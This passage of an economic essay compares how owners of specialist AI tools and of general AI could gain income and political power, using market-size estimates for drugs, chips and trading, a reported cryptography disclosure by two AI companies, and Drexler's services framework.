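Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously but want evidence. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and its performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly. The result may not last long, since developers have stronger unreleased models, and much of AI research consists of writing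 code and running experiments that are easy to check.

### How much a specialist can earn

A specialist's yearly rent can't exceed what people spend in its market. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, put 2025 world sales of prescription drugs at about $1.7 trillion. The chip industry reported roughly $0.8 trillion in sales.

Trading has no comparable total. Jane Street, Hudson River Trading, Citadel Securities and XTX took in about $69 billion in 2025, and JPMorgan Chase made $35.8 billion from trading. If nine other banks had matched JPMorgan, the ten banks and four trading firms would together have made about $400 billion. This estimate leaves out smaller trading firms, as well as hedge funds, whose profits include ordinary investment gains.

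The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate work in general, estimates that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, including $18 trillion in the United States. Drago and Laine link to this estimate. Mechanize has an incentive to estimate high, but the US figure is about right, since workers receive about 60% of the income in an economy of about $30 trillion.

| Source of income | Yearly total ($ trillion) | Compared with world labor income (%) |
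|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Chips | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Trading (rough estimate) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| All three markets | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| All paid work | 60 | 100 |

A company that took every dollar spent on drugs, chips and trading would collect less than 5% of what workers earn. It couldn't keep all of that, because it would also have to pay for factories, materials and wages. The drug figure is based on list prices, before the discounts many buyers get. A company that only licenses chip-design software can't collect more than chipmakers spend on design.

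A more realistic owner might design drugs that account for a tenth of world drug sales and keep a fifth of that revenue as rent. It would earn $34 billion a year, slightly less than Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 and about 0.06% of world labor income.

Patent expiry also limits how long a dominant drug can earn a high income. Sales of obesity drugs reached nearly $66 billion in 2025, but semaglutide, one of the most important, was due to lose patent protection in 2026 in countries including China, India and Canada. According to IQVIA, nearly 40% of the world's adults with obesity live in the countries where it was due to lose protection.

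The developers of general AI wouldn't collect all $60 trillion either. If their systems took over half of all paid work and cost a fifth as much as the people they replaced, the developers would have $6 trillion in revenue, twice the total for the three specialist markets. The other $24 trillion once paid to those workers would go to employers as savings or to customers as lower prices. If many developers offered equally good systems, they might have to charge little more than the cost of running them. A developer with no competitors could charge nearly as much as the workers had earned.

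So general AI has a much higher revenue ceiling, but its owners would reach it only if they faced little competition. They would need revenue equal to about 5% of current wages to match everything spent in the three markets.

The limit on specialists' revenue can also rise, because new products can create new spending. Obesity drug sales grew by nearly 90%, or almost $31 billion, in one year. A drug that slowed aging could be worth far more than any current medicine. IQVIA (2026) forecasts a world drug market of about $2.6 trillion by 2030, but that forecast too mostly covers medicines much like today's.

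An owner can become politically important without a large share of world income. The imaginary drug company's $34 billion a year is about two and a half times the $13.4 billion that all sides had spent on the 2026 US midterms by mid-October. Jane Street's profit in the first quarter of 2026 could have paid for three quarters of that spending. Political donations don't reliably get donors what they want, but owners of specialist AI could afford to spend much more on politics than they do now.

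### A secret that nobody sells

Some knowledge gives its owner power without earning any revenue. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

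The financial effects began before the statement came out. That week the National Security Agency, which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies supported the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. Investors were also reacting to rumors, including one that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Anyone who knew in advance what the agency would announce could have made a fortune, though there is no sign that anyone did.

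A weakness in encryption could be worth even more to a spy agency, if someone can turn it into a practical attack, because the agency could read messages that their senders believed were private. Upgrading the encryption would protect new messages, but might not protect those the agency had already recorded. None of this would appear in sales figures, so a ceiling based on spending is a poor guide to the tool's value.

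The advantage seems unlikely to stay exclusive for long. Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, and they point out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The secret also loses value as more systems switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

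Withholding a discovery like this may well be responsible, because publishing the method could help criminals, but it leaves two companies and one government with knowledge that everyone else lacks. According to Caputo and colleagues, the companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and outside experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

The case also makes specialists and general AI harder to tell apart. Inside each company, the unreleased model works like a proprietary specialist in cryptography, since it finds what human experts had missed and outsiders can't use it. The companies are tightening safeguards on the models they sell and the ones they use internally, to keep them from helping anyone devise new attacks on common encryption. Customers may therefore get a general model without one of its most powerful specialist skills, and the developers' own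 staff should face limits on that skill too.

A company like XTX spends years and large sums building a tool for one field, while the developer of a general model may discover a superhuman skill when testing a system it built for other reasons. The developer can then decide, field by field, whether to sell such skills, use them itself or withhold them.

### General ability from many specialists

Specialists can also add up to general AI. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out this idea in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes AI as a set of services that each do a limited task. Translation is his example of a service that can require enormous knowledge and still do only one task.

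Developing a new AI service involves a series of tasks that AI services can also perform. If a hospital wants a tool that schedules operations, one service can interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Another can propose designs, a third can train and test a model, and a fourth can monitor its performance and suggest improvements. None of the four can run a hospital or has plans of its own, but the same four could also build tools for airlines and courts. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, says that "comprehensive" in the framework's name takes the place of "general" in artificial general intelligence.

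AI research consists of tasks like these, so the services could also improve one another. Drexler therefore expects that AI can speed up its own development without a single system that does everything. If he is right, a ban on general agents would not prevent a runaway lead.

Drexler's account did not emphasize single large models, but companies have since put much of this generality into them. They have also mixed the two approaches. General agents that design chips do much better when they can use specialist software, and companies often run many agents with separate jobs.

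Drexler thinks automated research is compatible with either strong or weak centralization. If thousands of companies each owned one service and sold it to the others, the result would resemble today's economy. A single company that owned the services that build all other services would effectively have general AI. He also notes that central development has the advantage of letting a developer combine what many copies of a system learn. For example, a company with a million self-driving cars can use the experience of each to improve all of them.

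### One owner, many tools

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has collected more specialists than most companies. It is the main backer of Isomorphic Labs, uses AlphaChip to lay out its own chips, develops the general model Gemini, and owns part of Anthropic. It can move people, computing power and methods between its own projects without waiting for rivals to publish theirs. But outside investors also own part of Isomorphic, and there is no public evidence that skill at designing drugs helps with designing chips. For now, Alphabet's specialists look more like separate businesses than parts of one general system.

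Several specialists in separate markets together earn roughly the sum of what each would earn alone. The trading tool in the earlier capacity-limit example made at most $3 billion a year. An owner would need 2,000 equally profitable tools to earn $6 trillion, the revenue general AI would bring in if it did half the world's work at a fifth of the cost.

Replacing workers is different because the last few tasks matter most. Suppose running a port takes 100 kinds of work and one company's specialist AIs can do 99 of them. The crane mechanics who do the remaining kind can still shut down the port, so they can demand high pay and the owner has to listen to them. Automating their work would add only one more kind of work to the 99, but it would remove the last workers with any leverage. A growing collection of specialist AIs could therefore seem harmless for a long time and then become much more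 dangerous over a few years.

Such a collection would be easier to build unnoticed than one large general model. Some specialists, such as AlphaFold and the drug-design model OpenDDE, took relatively little computing power to train, and Renaissance has kept its trading methods secret for decades. Competition authorities might not notice the collection because they examine one market at a time. A company with 10% of the sales in each of 50 markets adds only 100 points to each market's Herfindahl index, while they start to become concerned when the index reaches 1,000.

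However, each specialist needs its own data, experts and customers, and buying 50 specialist companies would attract attention even if no single purchase did. A general model spreads much of its training cost over every field where people use it. If general models become good enough, collecting specialists one at a time may be a more expensive way to get the same abilities.

### Will general AI erode specialists' rents?

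If anyone can ask a general model to build a good trading system or find a promising drug, the owners of specialist tools lose much of their advantage. Some of this may already be happening. General agents can design parts of chips, and newcomers can build cheaply on open models, including DeepSeek's. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they do, rents would probably shift to companies that have something the models can't supply, such as private data, factories or permission to sell a drug.

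But a general developer may prefer to keep the best uses for itself. The trading tool earns $3 billion a year for a single owner, while ten firms competing in the same market with identical copies earn about $1 billion in total. A developer that sold the tool to all ten could charge them at most that total. It could collect nearly three times as much by using the tool itself or selling it to one firm. It could also sell to all ten and limit how much each could trade, though competition authorities might object.

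The incentive is weaker in drug design. Ten companies can use the same model on ten different diseases without reducing one another's sales, so the developer can earn more by selling to all of them. General AI is therefore more likely to concentrate rents where its users compete for the same profits, as in trading.

Drago and Laine expect AI companies to sell their systems to every industry, taking a share of all economic activity, and also to try to enter their customers' businesses. Competition is the main obstacle. If five companies sold equally good general models, one that refused to sell its model's trading skills would lose customers to the other four, and none of the five could charge much.

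Whether rents erode or become concentrated therefore depends largely on what the leading developers keep private. A public model six months behind the best private one might be good enough for most office work, but in a contest where the fastest or most accurate system takes nearly everything, a six-month lead could let the developer win most of the money.

### How quickly any of this could happen

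Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, to set the pace of progress. They criticize predictions that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, because drugs still have to go through years of trials. But they also think it's a mistake to stop at that criticism without asking whether regulators and scientists could make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers.

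In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, but slowly. They argue that in fields where mistakes can kill people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

If they are right, general AI loses more of its expected impact than specialists do, at least for some years. Before AI can replace most workers, millions of companies and government offices have to reorganize, and many will do it badly or slowly. XTX, by contrast, can use a better forecast immediately, without anyone's permission. Specialist drug models fall in between, since a single company can use one at once but has to wait years to sell the drugs it finds.

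Slow change would also give voters time to respond while their work still matters. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and cautious managers could delay the loss of jobs, but they expect competition to overcome the delay. A law firm that keeps its junior staff may lose clients to one that replaces them with AI. Evidence from the next few years could help settle this disagreement about the strength of competition. Drago and Laine's view will become more plausible if early adopters of AI quickly take customers from their competitors.

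Slow adoption protects well against mass unemployment, but the cryptographic findings suggest that it protects much less against a secret that a few people can use on their own. Markets moved within days of the first public warnings, although no company had reorganized and no member of the public had used the models involved. A coup with AI-controlled weapons could be just as sudden.

### The channels compared

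The ratings below are judgments. Those for specialists draw on the records of trading, drug and chip companies, while those for general AI rest more on theory, because no system has yet replaced most human work.

| Channel | Specialists | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | **Moderate.** A few owners earn billions, but the size of the market and the capacity limit hold profits down. | **Potentially very strong.** It could earn money from work in almost every industry, unless competing developers push prices down. |
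| Data loop | **Moderate.** Use improves the tool, but each addition helps less and old data lose value. | **Moderate to strong.** Customers in many fields supply data, and the AI may help build its successor. Chips and electricity limit the speed. |
| Denial of access | **Strong where there is no substitute,** as with advanced chip-design software. Weak for a trading model that nobody else uses. | **Potentially strong** once customers have reorganized around one system. Weak while several developers offer similar ones. |
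| Patents | **Strong in drug design,** where a short lead can secure a molecule for 20 years. Weak in trading, which relies on secrecy. | **Moderate to strong.** It could produce inventions in many fields, but each still needs testing and has to meet the same legal standards. |
| Conversion | **Moderate.** Profits pay for political campaigns and stakes in AI companies, with uncertain results. | **Strong.** Its owner would have the money and could also use the AI directly for persuasion, hacking or planning. |
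| Replacement of labor | **Weak for one tool.** It becomes strong only if one owner's tools cover nearly every essential task. | **Potentially very strong.** It could end the need for most office workers and officials. Replacing soldiers and manual workers also takes robots. |
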